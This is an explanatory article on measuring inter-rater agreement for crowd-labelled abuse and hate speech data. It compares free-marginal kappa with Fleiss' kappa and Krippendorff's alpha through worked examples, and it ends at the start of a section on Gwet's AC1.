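# Measuring agreement among many crowd raters: free-marginal kappa and its alternatives for abuse labels

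## What an agreement figure for crowd labels is meant to show

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who independently label the same items choose the same labels. Psychologists, physicians and media researchers have long measured it, as do researchers who build data sets of abusive language. Software that detects abuse learns from comments that people have labelled and is tested on others labelled the same way. Because there is no answer key for whether a remark is abusive, agreement among the people who labelled it is often the only evidence of quality that comes with the data. Researchers usually report it as a single number.

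### From a crowd job to a count table

A typical labeling job starts with several thousand comments and a short, fixed list of categories, such as hateful, abusive and neutral. The researcher writes instructions and pays three to five raters on a crowd platform to choose one category for each comment. Nearly all raters work through a batch and leave, so the people who judged the first comment are rarely the people who judged the thousandth.

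*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) used Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants, to find out which German TikTok comments expressed hostility to immigrants. Six of the eight people who signed up passed a qualification test, and they labelled 5,000 comments for $416. Only 1,200 of the comments went to more than one rater. The other 3,800 got a single label each and cannot enter any agreement figure, so applying the figure to them is extrapolation. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.6 million labels for 540,000 tweets, with three raters per tweet choosing between hate, offensive and neutral. Its raters were trained native speakers, not crowd workers, but the data have the same structure.

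Most coefficients for many raters start from a count table with one row per item and one column per category. Each cell holds the number of raters who chose that category for that item. The invented example below covers six comments with three raters each, and adds a last column for use in the next step.

| Comment | Hateful | Abusive | Neutral | Matching pairs of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
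| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 4 | 3 | 11 | 14 of 18 |

The table does not record who gave which label, so anyone who may later want to look at individual raters should also keep the raw file.

### Agreement beyond chance

Observed agreement, written Po, is the share of rater pairs on the same item who chose the same category, averaged over items. Pairs are the natural unit because they capture partial agreement. Comment B's three raters form three pairs, and only the pair who both said "abusive" match, so the comment scores one third. With five raters, a four-to-one split gives six matching pairs out of ten, and a three-to-two split gives four. Over the whole table, Po is 14/18, or 0.78.

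Observed agreement (Po) is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons. First, having fewer categories raises Po by itself, because two raters who label at random will match half the time with two equally likely categories but only a third of the time with three. Second, uneven categories also raise Po. If 95% of items belong to one category and both raters use it 95% of the time without reading anything, they will match on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than labelling at random in those proportions.

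Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by moving the zero point. Nearly all of them have the form

(Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Pe is chance agreement, the level that the coefficient treats as zero. The bottom of the fraction is the room that chance leaves for real agreement, and the top is how much of that room the raters filled. Suppose raters who ignored the comments would pick each of the three categories equally often. Then Pe is 1/3, and the table above gives (0.78 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters matched less often than chance would have had them do.

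Pe comes from a model of how people would label without reading, and more than one model is reasonable. If the imaginary raters keep to the proportions in the bottom row of the table (mostly neutral, a few hateful), Pe rises to 0.45 and the coefficient for the same 18 labels is 0.60. Agreement coefficients differ almost entirely in which model they use.

### Label shares, prevalence and rater bias

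The proportions in the bottom row are the label shares: 22% hateful, 17% abusive and 61% neutral. Statisticians call them marginals because they sit in the margin of the table. They are easy to confuse with prevalence, which is how common a category is among the items. Label shares estimate prevalence only as accurately as the raters label the items.

Prevalence in a labelled data set also depends largely on how the researcher samples. Tonneau and colleagues drew tweets at random from a full day of Twitter and found that 0.29% were hateful. Hakimi and colleagues used one language model to pick out comments about immigration and a second to flag the hostile ones, then sampled so that flagged comments made up 40% of the batch. Among the comments labelled by several human raters, a majority of raters found hostility in 21.7%.

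Such choices affect agreement. In *AfriHate* (2025), a set of abuse data sets in 15 African languages, free-marginal kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, ranges from 0.46 to 0.81. Kinyarwanda and Twi are among the highest, possibly because for those languages the researchers collected only tweets that already looked abusive or hateful. More generally, *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) notes that the same raters can get different kappa values in two populations if the condition they are looking for is more common in one.

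Rater bias is a separate matter. It means that one rater uses a category more than another does, and it doesn't imply prejudice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) gives an example from posts on X protesting against the withdrawal of an OpenAI model. Two people labelled all 1,482 posts for, among other things, whether the chatbot was taking the place of a human partner. One said yes to 1.8% of the posts and the other to 7.7%.

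Raters also disagree about abuse labels, since people differ in how harsh a remark must be before they call it hate. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a widely used collection of posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. They found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive", which fits raters setting different thresholds for hate. Posts that are hard to place would produce the same split, so the pattern doesn't prove that raters' thresholds differ.

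### Reproducible labels, correct labels and the majority label

People ask an agreement figure to settle three things which can easily come apart.

The coefficients can indicate whether other raters from the same pool, with the same instructions, would produce much the same labels. This reproducibility is usually called reliability. It requires that raters work alone from instructions fixed in advance, and that the researcher can say how the raters were chosen. Crowd work does fairly well, at least on independence. Artstein and Poesio point out that experts who have collaborated for years may agree because they know the purpose of the research, and outsiders could not reproduce that agreement.

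Low reliability often means poor instructions, and an agreement figure is good for detecting this kind of problem. Hakimi and colleagues first asked pilot raters one overall question and got a Fleiss' kappa (a many-rater coefficient that estimates chance agreement from the label shares) of 0.175. They then split the task into two yes/no questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. In the next pilot, Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.49.

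Agreement does not show whether the labels are correct, which is a question of validity. Artstein and Poesio remark that two observers may share a prejudice and be wrong together. If a crowd reads a friendly use of a dialect word as an insult, agreement will be high even though the label is wrong. Low agreement, in turn, may come from real ambiguity in the material rather than bad work, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the crowd. Hakimi and colleagues asked an expert to relabel 120 of their comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and the expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them.

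That is decent but limited evidence. With 120 comments, the uncertainty range is roughly 81% to 93%. The expert also answered the same two questions as the crowd, so the check shows that the raters applied the definition of hostility as an expert would, but not whether the definition is a good one.

Data sets very often combine their raters' votes into a single majority label for each item. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech data sets, counts 48 that settled disagreements this way. The majority label can be much more trustworthy than the agreement between individual raters suggests. Suppose there are two equally common categories, and each rater picks the right one 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two raters will then match on only 68% of items, which gives a coefficient of 0.36 if chance agreement is one half. But the majority of three raters is right about 90% of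 the time, and the majority of five about 94%.

Something like this seems to have happened in the TikTok job. Alpha was 0.43 on the main batch of comments with three raters each, which many readers would call poor. Yet the expert agreed with the majority most of the time, and agreement rose to 96.3% on comments where the crowd had been unanimous. Of the 14 comments where the expert disagreed with the majority, at least ten must therefore have been ones the crowd had also disagreed on.

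The 80% calculation assumes that each comment has a right answer, which raters sometimes miss by accident. That assumption is often doubtful for abuse. If 60% of a pool would sincerely call a comment hateful and 40% would not, the majority vote of three randomly drawn raters will match the minority's view about 35% of the time, so the label depends partly on which raters are drawn.

### Why Cohen's kappa does not fit a changing pool

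The best-known coefficient is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters who label the same items. It estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. In an example by Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and they match on 70. One calls 40 of them statements, the other 30. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "statement" on 0.4 × 0.3 of the items and "request" on 0.6 × 0.7, for a chance agreement of 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), about 0.35.

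A crowd job has no fixed pair of raters. Its export file may well have columns headed "rater 1", "rater 2" and "rater 3", but different workers fill each column on different rows, so a column's label shares don't reflect any one person's habits. Averaging kappa over all real pairs of workers doesn't solve this, because two workers may share too few comments. For example, if 200 workers label 5,000 comments, with three workers per comment, there are 19,900 possible pairs of workers but only 15,000 pairs of labels, so two given workers share less than one comment on average.

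Cohen's kappa also differs in principle from coefficients that pool all raters' label shares. When two raters use a category at different rates, Cohen's kappa attributes part of the resulting disagreement to chance and doesn't count it against them. That may suit a researcher interested in two particular people, but someone who wants to know whether the next batch of workers would give the same labels should count every disagreement, systematic or not. Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend the pooled coefficients. The gap is usually small (pooling gives 0.34 instead of 0.35 in their example) and shrinks as raters are added. With 18 raters, they found no difference before the third decimal place. The main objection to Cohen's kappa for crowd labels is therefore that there is no sensible way to compute it.

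*Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended the method to data in which every item has the same number of raters but not necessarily the same people. Its example used 30 patients, each diagnosed by six psychiatrists from a pool of 43. Crowd labels have the same structure. Cohen's kappa is still appropriate for comparing two fixed sources, as when Hakimi and colleagues compared their expert with the majority label and got 0.73. It also suits a team small enough that every pair of raters labels many of the same items, such as their six raters, whose mean pairwise kappa was 0.47.

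### The same labels, different scores

Several coefficients for many raters remain once Cohen's kappa is ruled out, and the choice among them can change the agreement figure greatly. In *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, Quarfoot and Levine (2016) had eight experts rate 12 geometry problems on 14 nine-point scales, and computed five coefficients for each scale. For the scale on how authentic a problem was, the coefficients ranged from 0.11 to 0.74. With so few problems and raters, each value is very uncertain, but sampling noise doesn't explain the spread, because all five were computed from the same ratings. The coefficients were close together on scales where the experts had used the whole range, and far apart where most ratings were clustered at one end.

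Abuse labels tend to fall mostly into one category. The two people who labeled the posts about the OpenAI model agreed on 93.6% of them for the substitution category. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed to stay stable when labels are unevenly distributed, was 0.93, while Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29.

Published agreement figures for hate speech vary widely. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) lists figures including a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.982. These two come from different data sets with different instructions, so it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone how much of the difference is due to the coefficient.

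Tonneau and colleagues' data allow a cleaner comparison. Their raters marked tweets for scams as well as hate, and few tweets are scams. Raw agreement on the scam labels was above 97%, but Fleiss' kappa averaged only 0.25 across eight languages, with 0.16 for Spanish and 0.17 for German. Free-marginal kappa, which has a chance level of one half when there are two categories, would be at least (0.97 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.94. A reader would probably discard the scam labels after seeing only the Fleiss' kappa, but use them without further checks after seeing only the free-marginal kappa.

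## Computing free-marginal kappa step by step

Free-marginal kappa is the simplest chance-corrected coefficient for many raters, because its chance level depends only on the number of categories. Justus Randolph introduced it in the 2005 conference paper *Free-Marginal Multirater Kappa* (ERIC ED490661). "Free" means that raters may put as many items as they like into each category. The calculation starts from the count table described earlier and takes five steps.

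1. Check that every row of the table adds up to the same number of raters, m.
2. In each row, multiply each count by the count minus one, add up the results and divide by m(m − 1). This is the share of rater pairs who matched on that item.
3. Average these shares over all rows to get Po.
4. Divide 1 by the number of categories, k, to get Pe.
5. Calculate (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe).

In the notation of *CATEKAPPA* (2026), a paper about a web tool for agreement studies, the second step is

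p_i = [n_i1(n_i1 − 1) + … + n_ik(n_ik − 1)] / [m(m − 1)]

where n_ij is the number of raters who put item i in category j. If three raters choose "neutral", each of them has two others who match, and 3 × 2 counts every matching pair twice. The bottom of the fraction also counts every pair twice, so the doubling cancels. Perktold (2012), in *Source code for statsmodels.stats.inter_rater*, part of a Python statistics library, uses an equivalent shortcut that is handy in a spreadsheet: square the counts in the row, add them up and subtract m, then divide by m(m − 1).

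Randolph illustrated the coefficient with two small sets of labels, each with three raters, four items and two categories. One set has six yes and six no labels, and the other has ten yes and two no labels. The order of the items makes no difference.

| Item | Balanced set: yes | Balanced set: no | Lopsided set: yes | Lopsided set: no | Item agreement in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
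| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0.667 |

For item 3, the second step gives (2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/(3 × 2) = 1/3. The average over the four items is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3)/4 = 0.667. With two categories, Pe is 0.5, so the coefficient is (0.667 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.33.

Free-marginal kappa is 0.33 for both sets, because they differ only in which category the raters agreed on. On item 2, for example, all three raters say no in the balanced set and yes in the lopsided one. Fleiss' kappa, which uses the column totals, is 0.33 for the balanced set and −0.20 for the lopsided one.

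### Where 1/k comes from

In the chance model, raters pick a category without reading the comment, with equal odds for each. Two such raters both pick a particular category with probability 1/k × 1/k = 1/k². There are k categories, so the probability that they agree is k × 1/k² = 1/k. Artstein and Poesio give the derivation.

Adding raters doesn't change the agreement expected by chance, since Po is an average over pairs and every pair guessing at random has the same 1/k chance of matching. Three raters who toss coins over a yes/no question will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one the rest of the time. Their expected item agreement is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as for two raters.

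A simple model of rating also leads to the formula and gives values between 0 and 1 a concrete meaning. Suppose all raters pick the same category for clear comments and guess with equal odds among the k categories for the rest. If c is the share of clear comments, then Po = c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives free-marginal kappa. Maxwell derived a two-category version from a similar model in 1977. Randolph's 0.33 is what we would expect if a third of the items were clear and raters guessed on the others.

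The same value also fits a different model of the raters. Suppose that each rater independently knows the right category with probability s and otherwise guesses with equal odds among the k categories. Two raters then always match when both know, and match 1/k of the time when at least one is guessing, so the coefficient equals s². In the earlier example, raters picked the right one of two categories 80% of the time. That is the same as knowing the answer 60% of the time and tossing a coin otherwise, which is why their coefficient was 0.6², or 0.36.

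Neither account describes abuse labelling very well. Raters who can't decide about a sarcastic remark on immigrants probably tend to choose neutral, and raters who set different thresholds for hate aren't guessing. So a coefficient of 0.33 doesn't prove that a third of the comments were clear.

### A rescaling of observed agreement

Because Pe depends only on k, the formula simplifies to

free-marginal kappa = (k × Po − 1) / (k − 1)

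For a given number of categories k, free-marginal kappa is a linear function of Po. With two categories it is 2Po − 1, which is the share of pairs who matched minus the share who didn't. With three it is 1.5Po − 0.5. Adding (1 − kappa)/k to kappa gives Po again. The six invented comments had a free-marginal kappa of 0.67 with three categories, so their observed agreement was 0.67 + 0.33/3 = 0.78.

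The coefficient therefore depends only on Po and k, so it ranks batches labelled with the same categories in the same order as Po does. The 0.94 for the scam labels of Tonneau and colleagues is no better evidence than their raw agreement that raters can recognise a scam, since nearly all the matching pairs may have matched on "not a scam".

The rescaling gives tasks with different numbers of categories a common zero. This is useful only if picking categories with equal odds is a reasonable model of bad labelling in each task.

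### One, zero and below zero

As with other chance-corrected coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement, but here 0 means the agreement expected from raters who pick each category with equal odds. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that a fixed baseline can give a positive coefficient even to raters who label independently at random, if they all favour the same category. For example, two people who click "not abusive" on 90% of comments without reading any of them will match on 82%, which gives a free-marginal kappa of 0.64.

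Artstein and Poesio give the lowest possible value for two raters as −Pe/(1 − Pe), which for free-marginal kappa with k categories is −1/(k − 1). Two raters who never agree on a yes/no question therefore get −1. The lowest value is −0.5 with three categories and −0.11 with ten.

With three raters and a yes/no question, the coefficient cannot reach −1. At least two raters must choose the same answer, so at least one of the three pairs matches. Po therefore can't fall below 1/3, and the coefficient can't fall below (1/3 − 1/2)/(1/2) = −1/3. Menzner and Leidner give the general minimum of Po for a two-way choice as (m − 1)/(2m) when the number of raters m is odd, and (m − 2)/(2(m − 1)) when it is even. For five raters the minimum is 0.4, so the lowest possible coefficient is −0.2.

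With three categories, three raters can all choose different labels, which gives a kappa of −0.5. Five raters disagree most when they split two-two-one. Two of their ten pairs then match, so their lowest possible kappa is −0.2, the same as with two categories.

Negative values thus have a much smaller range than positive ones, and the range shrinks as raters are added. A coefficient of −0.2 from five raters on a yes/no question means that every comment split three to two, the worst possible outcome, even though the value looks only slightly below chance. A researcher who gets a clearly negative value on a large batch should check the raw file first. If three raters judge every comment the same way, but one of them has swapped the codes for yes and no, every comment splits two to one and the coefficient is exactly −1/3.

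### More categories, higher score

Since 1/k shrinks as k grows, the same observed agreement gives a higher coefficient when the form has more categories. The table below varies k at two levels of Po. The last column gives the observed agreement needed for a coefficient of 0.67, which Artstein and Poesio mention as an accepted threshold in computational linguistics.

| Categories (k) | Chance agreement | Free-marginal kappa if Po = 0.667 | Free-marginal kappa if Po = 0.90 | Po needed for 0.67 |
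|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The coefficient equals the observed agreement Po minus (1 − Po)/(k − 1). Going from two categories to three therefore halves the gap between the coefficient and Po, and each later category narrows it by less. The number of categories matters little when raters nearly always agree, but it matters a good deal when Po is between 0.6 and 0.8, as it often is for abuse labels.

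William Scott, who devised a precursor of Fleiss' kappa, objected to this property in 1955. As Artstein and Poesio report his objection, a researcher can raise the score by adding categories that raters would never use. Suppose Randolph's yes/no form had also listed eight irrelevant options that nobody picked. Free-marginal kappa would rise from 0.33 to 0.63 with the same labels. Artstein and Poesio add that the coefficient gives higher scores to very fine-grained category schemes, as long as most of the categories rarely appear in the data.

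AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, calls this criticism unfounded. Gwet argues that adding dummy categories to raise a coefficient is malpractice, and that looking for a statistical fix for a rigged study is a waste of time.

This deals with cheating, but the problem also arises when nobody cheats. A researcher may list ten kinds of abuse in good faith, from racism to threats, and find only two or three of them in a particular sample. That researcher still benefits from a chance level of 0.10, while a colleague who asked "abusive or not?" and saw the same observed agreement has a chance level of 0.50. However, more categories usually give raters more ways to disagree, which lowers Po, so Scott's objection applies fully only to categories that raters barely use.

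The coefficient is similarly inflated when raters may tick any number of tags and the researcher treats each tag as a yes/no question with a chance level of one half. Menzner and Leidner describe three people who tagged news sentences with a list of 31 types of bias. On one sentence, one rater ticked two tags and another ticked three different ones. They matched only on the 26 tags that neither had ticked, which gives an observed agreement of 0.84 and a coefficient of 0.68. Here k is always 2, so the long list inflates Po instead of lowering the chance level.

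Randolph advises using as few categories as one can justify. Merging categories can lower the score, but it often raises it because it removes disagreement. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* examines how the value for a full table relates to the values for tables with merged categories, using the two-rater version of the coefficient. When two of k categories are merged, the formula above implies that the coefficient rises if more than 1/(k − 1)² of all disagreeing pairs were split between those two categories. With three categories, the threshold is a quarter.

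In HateXplain, which has three categories, 42.6% of the disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive". If that is a share of disagreeing pairs, merging the two would raise free-marginal kappa. In the six invented comments, merging "hateful" and "abusive" removes half of the disagreement and raises kappa from 0.67 to 0.78. Whether to merge depends on what the labels are for. A data set meant to separate illegal hate speech from rudeness needs both categories, even if merging them would raise kappa.

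### Whether "unsure" counts

The formula treats k as given, but k is often ambiguous on real forms. Many forms have a button for "unsure" or "can't tell", and some offer a category that nobody chooses.

Suppose the form for the six invented comments had included "can't tell". If nobody chose it, Po remains 0.78, and the coefficient is 0.67 if the researcher leaves the option out of the category count (k = 3) and 0.70 if the researcher includes it (k = 4). Suppose instead that the rater who called comment C abusive had chosen "can't tell". If the researcher treats this as a fourth category, comment C still has one matching pair out of three and the coefficient is 0.70. If the researcher treats it as a missing label, comment C has two labels left, both neutral, and its agreement rises to 1. Po is then 0.89 and the coefficient, with k = 3, is 0.83.

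Deleting "can't tell" labels tends to raise kappa, because it removes labels from the comments that people found hard. Deletion is defensible if raters used the button to mean "I can't read this language" or "the video doesn't load". If they meant "I can't decide whether this is abuse", their hesitation is evidence about the comment, and the labels belong in the table.

Under the chance model, a rater who clicks at random can click any button on the form. This suggests that k should be the number of options raters could choose, including any that nobody chose but excluding any whose labels the researcher has deleted. It is best to settle this before the labels come in, and to report k, Po and the number of deleted labels along with the coefficient. If an option went unused, a careful report also gives the coefficient calculated without it, since that is the case Scott had in mind.

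Software doesn't follow this rule by default. In the Python library statsmodels, the function for Fleiss' kappa also computes free-marginal kappa if the user sets its method to "randolph", and it takes k to be the number of columns in the count table. But the helper function that builds the table from raw labels leaves out any category with no labels. The fix given in the documentation is to code the categories as whole numbers from 0 upwards and set n_cat to the number of categories. Unused categories then stay in the table as columns of zeros.

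The R package irrCAC has the same default. According to *bp.coeff.raw*, the help page for its version of the coefficient, the calculation includes only categories that raters used unless the user supplies the full list in categ.labels. The input has one column per rater, but a column can mix different crowd workers because this coefficient doesn't use individual raters' habits. Randolph also offers a free web calculator, which according to SciCrunch's *Online Kappa Calculator* (2022) handles any number of cases, categories or raters.

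The default does the most harm when a researcher computes the coefficient separately for many small batches and one category is rare. If hateful tweets are as rare as in Tonneau and colleagues' random sample (0.29%), about three quarters of batches of 100 tweets contain none. Raters may still label a tweet hateful by mistake, but in many batches they won't, and the program will use two categories instead of three without warning. With Po at 0.667, the coefficient for such a batch drops from 0.50 to 0.33. With Po at 0.95, it drops only from 0.925 to 0.90. If all raters call every tweet in the batch neutral, the table has a single column, Pe is 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, although the raters agreed perfectly.

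### One formula under many names

Randolph's coefficient is the many-rater form of an idea that researchers have proposed repeatedly. Gwet's chapter traces the oldest chance-corrected coefficient to Benini in 1901. The version with a chance level of 1/k is usually credited to Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein, who published it as S in a 1954 article on survey questions with a limited choice of answers. They wanted to adjust the agreement between two sources for the number of categories available. In *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement*, Zwick (1986) remarked that S "has reappeared in many guises".

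Holley and Guilford called the coefficient the G index in 1964 and, according to AgreeStat, were the first to study it formally as a measure of agreement between raters. Maxwell's 1977 version, for two categories, is called RE, for random error. Janson and Vegelius called the coefficient C in 1979, and Brennan and Prediger called it κn in 1981. Most of the earlier authors recommended it for two raters and two categories, while Brennan and Prediger recommended it for two raters and any number of categories. Many statisticians, and the R package, now name it after Brennan and Prediger.

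In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin derived the two-category formula differently, while trying to remove the effects of prevalence and rater bias from Cohen's kappa. They replaced the counts of yes–yes and no–no agreement with their average, did the same for the two kinds of disagreement, and computed Cohen's kappa on the result. This makes the two labels equally common, so chance agreement is one half and the coefficient is 2Po − 1. They called it prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), a name common in medical research.

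In 2005, Randolph combined the 1/k chance level with the pairwise observed agreement that Fleiss had used for many raters. With two raters, free-marginal kappa equals S and κn, and with two raters and two categories it also equals G, RE and PABAK. Readers can therefore interpret a value reported under any of these names in a paper on abuse labels the same way, and can calculate the observed agreement from it if the paper states the number of categories.

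## Computing Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 on the same labels

Randolph's two example sets each have twelve labels and a Po of 0.667, and ten of the labels in the lopsided set are yes. Free-marginal kappa is 0.33 for both sets because its chance term doesn't depend on the label shares. Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 all use the shares, and they move in different directions on the lopsided set. The table also includes the six invented comments from the start, which had three categories and a Po of 0.778.

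| Coefficient | Balanced set: Pe | Balanced set: value | Lopsided set: Pe | Lopsided set: value | Six comments: Pe | Six comments: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.722 | −0.20 | 0.451 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.455 | 0.39 | 0.697 | −0.10 | 0.418 | 0.62 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.500 | 0.33 | 0.278 | 0.54 | 0.275 | 0.69 |

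### Fleiss' kappa

The chance term of Fleiss' kappa is the sum of the squared label shares:

Pe = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Here p₁ is the number of labels in the first category divided by the number of all labels, and so on. The model is like two imaginary raters drawing labels at random from a bag that holds every label in the batch. The first rater puts the label back before the second draws. They both draw category 1 with probability p₁ × p₁, and adding up the categories gives the formula. Their draws depend only on how common each category is in the batch, not on the comment being labelled.

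For the balanced set, Pe is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, as with free-marginal kappa. For the lopsided set, it is (10/12)² + (2/12)² = 0.722. The observed agreement of 0.667 is lower than that, so the coefficient is (0.667 − 0.722)/(1 − 0.722) = −0.20.

Fleiss' kappa is negative, even though the raters were unanimous on two of the four items, because the two "no" labels fell on different items. Each time one rater said no, the other two said yes. No arrangement of ten yes and two no labels gives lower agreement. If both "no" labels had been on the same item, Po would have been 0.833 and Fleiss' kappa 0.40. In a set this small, moving a single "no" label to another item can change the coefficient by 0.60.

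Randolph's paper misprints the −0.20 once as −.02. It also has 0.34 where the exact value is 0.33, because rounding Po before subtracting gives (0.67 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.34. Rounding Po and Pe to two decimals would also turn −0.20 into −0.18, so it is safer to keep at least four decimals until the end.

*Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018) points out that Fleiss presented his kappa as an extension of Cohen's kappa, but that with two raters it gives the same value as Scott's pi, which pools the two raters' label shares. Two programs can therefore report slightly different values of "kappa" for the same pair of raters, and both can be correct.

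A category that no rater used adds 0² to the sum of squared category proportions, so it has no effect on Fleiss' kappa. Scott's objection to padding the form with irrelevant options therefore doesn't apply to Fleiss' kappa.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories by fixed rules. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, writes it in terms of disagreement:

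alpha = 1 − Do/De

Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. If no labels are missing and the categories have no order, Do is 1 − Po and De is 1 − Pe, so this is the usual formula rearranged. The difference from Fleiss' kappa is in how the imaginary raters draw from the bag: the first doesn't put the label back. If n₁ labels belong to category 1, and the bag holds n labels in total, then

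Pe = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + … + nₖ(nₖ − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

For the balanced set, the expected agreement in Krippendorff's alpha is (6 × 5 + 6 × 5)/(12 × 11) = 0.455, and alpha is 0.39. For the lopsided set, the expected agreement is (10 × 9 + 2 × 1)/(12 × 11) = 0.697, and alpha is −0.10.

Drawing without replacement makes sense because two raters on the same comment supply two separate labels, so a label is never paired with itself. It also means that alpha would average 0 over many random shuffles of the twelve labels among the four items, while Fleiss' kappa would average −1/(n − 1), or −0.09.

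Klein, following Gwet, lists four changes that turn Fleiss' kappa into alpha. Three of them matter only when labels are missing. The remaining one is the small-sample term, and with complete data it gives a simple conversion:

alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa)/n

For the lopsided set, this is −0.20 + 1.20/12 = −0.10. The correction shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 1,200 comments and three labels each, it is less than 0.0003 whenever Fleiss' kappa is positive. If a paper reports clearly different values for the two coefficients on a large batch, the batch probably has missing labels, or the researcher used a distance between categories.

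### Missing labels and degrees of abuse

Alpha can handle both because Krippendorff counts mismatches comment by comment. For each pair of different categories on a comment, he multiplies the two label counts and divides by the comment's total number of labels minus one. Comment B in the invented example has one hateful and two abusive labels, which gives 1 × 2/2 = 1. Comment C has one abusive and two neutral labels, which also gives 1. The other four comments have no mismatches.

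The expected side uses the column totals, which were 4 hateful, 3 abusive and 11 neutral. Their products are 4 × 3 = 12, 3 × 11 = 33 and 4 × 11 = 44. With 18 labels,

alpha = 1 − (18 − 1) × (1 + 1)/(12 + 33 + 44) = 0.62

The division uses each comment's own number of labels, so the same calculation can include comments with two, three or five labels. Comments with only one label drop out because there is no second label to compare.

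Krippendorff's own example has four observers and twelve units, with 7 of the 48 possible labels missing. Alpha leaves out one unit that has only a single label, so it uses 40 labels and comes to 0.743. Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, analysed the same data with a version of Fleiss' kappa that accepts missing labels, and got 0.761. Most of the difference comes from how the two coefficients average agreement across units. Alpha weights each unit by its number of labels, which gives a raw agreement of 0.80. The extended Fleiss' kappa gives every unit with at least two labels the same weight, which gives 0.818. Alpha can therefore be lower than Fleiss' kappa when labels are missing, which can't happen with complete data.

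Alpha also allows for partial disagreement. Suppose the three columns of the invented example were a severity scale of severe abuse, mild abuse and none. A rater who says "mild" when another says "severe" is closer than one who says "none". A common choice is the squared distance, where neighbouring categories are 1 apart and the two ends of the scale are 2² = 4 apart. Only the severe–none product changes:

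alpha = 1 − 17 × (1 + 1)/(12 + 33 + 4 × 44) = 0.85

Alpha rises from 0.62 without distances to 0.85 with squared distances because both disagreements were between adjacent labels. If the stray label on comment C had been "severe" instead of "mild", alpha would be 0.61 without distances and 0.66 with squared distances.

Krippendorff's alpha depends heavily on the choice of distance. Krippendorff's twelve units give an alpha of 0.743 for unordered categories, 0.815 for ranked ones and 0.849 with squared distances. Gwet reports a bigger jump, from 0.48 to 0.76, when he switched to squared distances on a data set in which five observers used a four-step scale to rate how competitive 40 newspaper articles made a political challenger look. An alpha of 0.76 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the distance.

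Krippendorff's distance for ranked categories depends on how many labels lie between two ranks, so the same disagreement can count more in one batch than in another. Gwet objects that such weights have no straightforward interpretation, and proposes fixed ones that depend only on the number of steps. On a three-step scale, a mismatch between neighbouring ranks counts as one third of a full disagreement with Gwet's weights and one quarter with squared distances. In the severity example, alpha is 0.84 with Krippendorff's ranked distance and 0.81 with Gwet's weights.

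Klein notes that any of these coefficients, not only alpha, can give partial credit on ordered categories if the researcher supplies suitable weights. The weighted form of AC1 is AC2.

Whether abuse labels have an order depends on the instructions. "None, mild, severe" is clearly ordered. "Neutral, abusive, hateful" is more doubtful, since many definitions of hate concern the group under attack, not the strength of the language. A politely worded call to deport an ethnic group may be hateful, while a furious insult to a football referee is only abusive. Giving partial credit when raters confuse the two would hide a distinction the researcher wanted them to make.

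### Gwet's AC1

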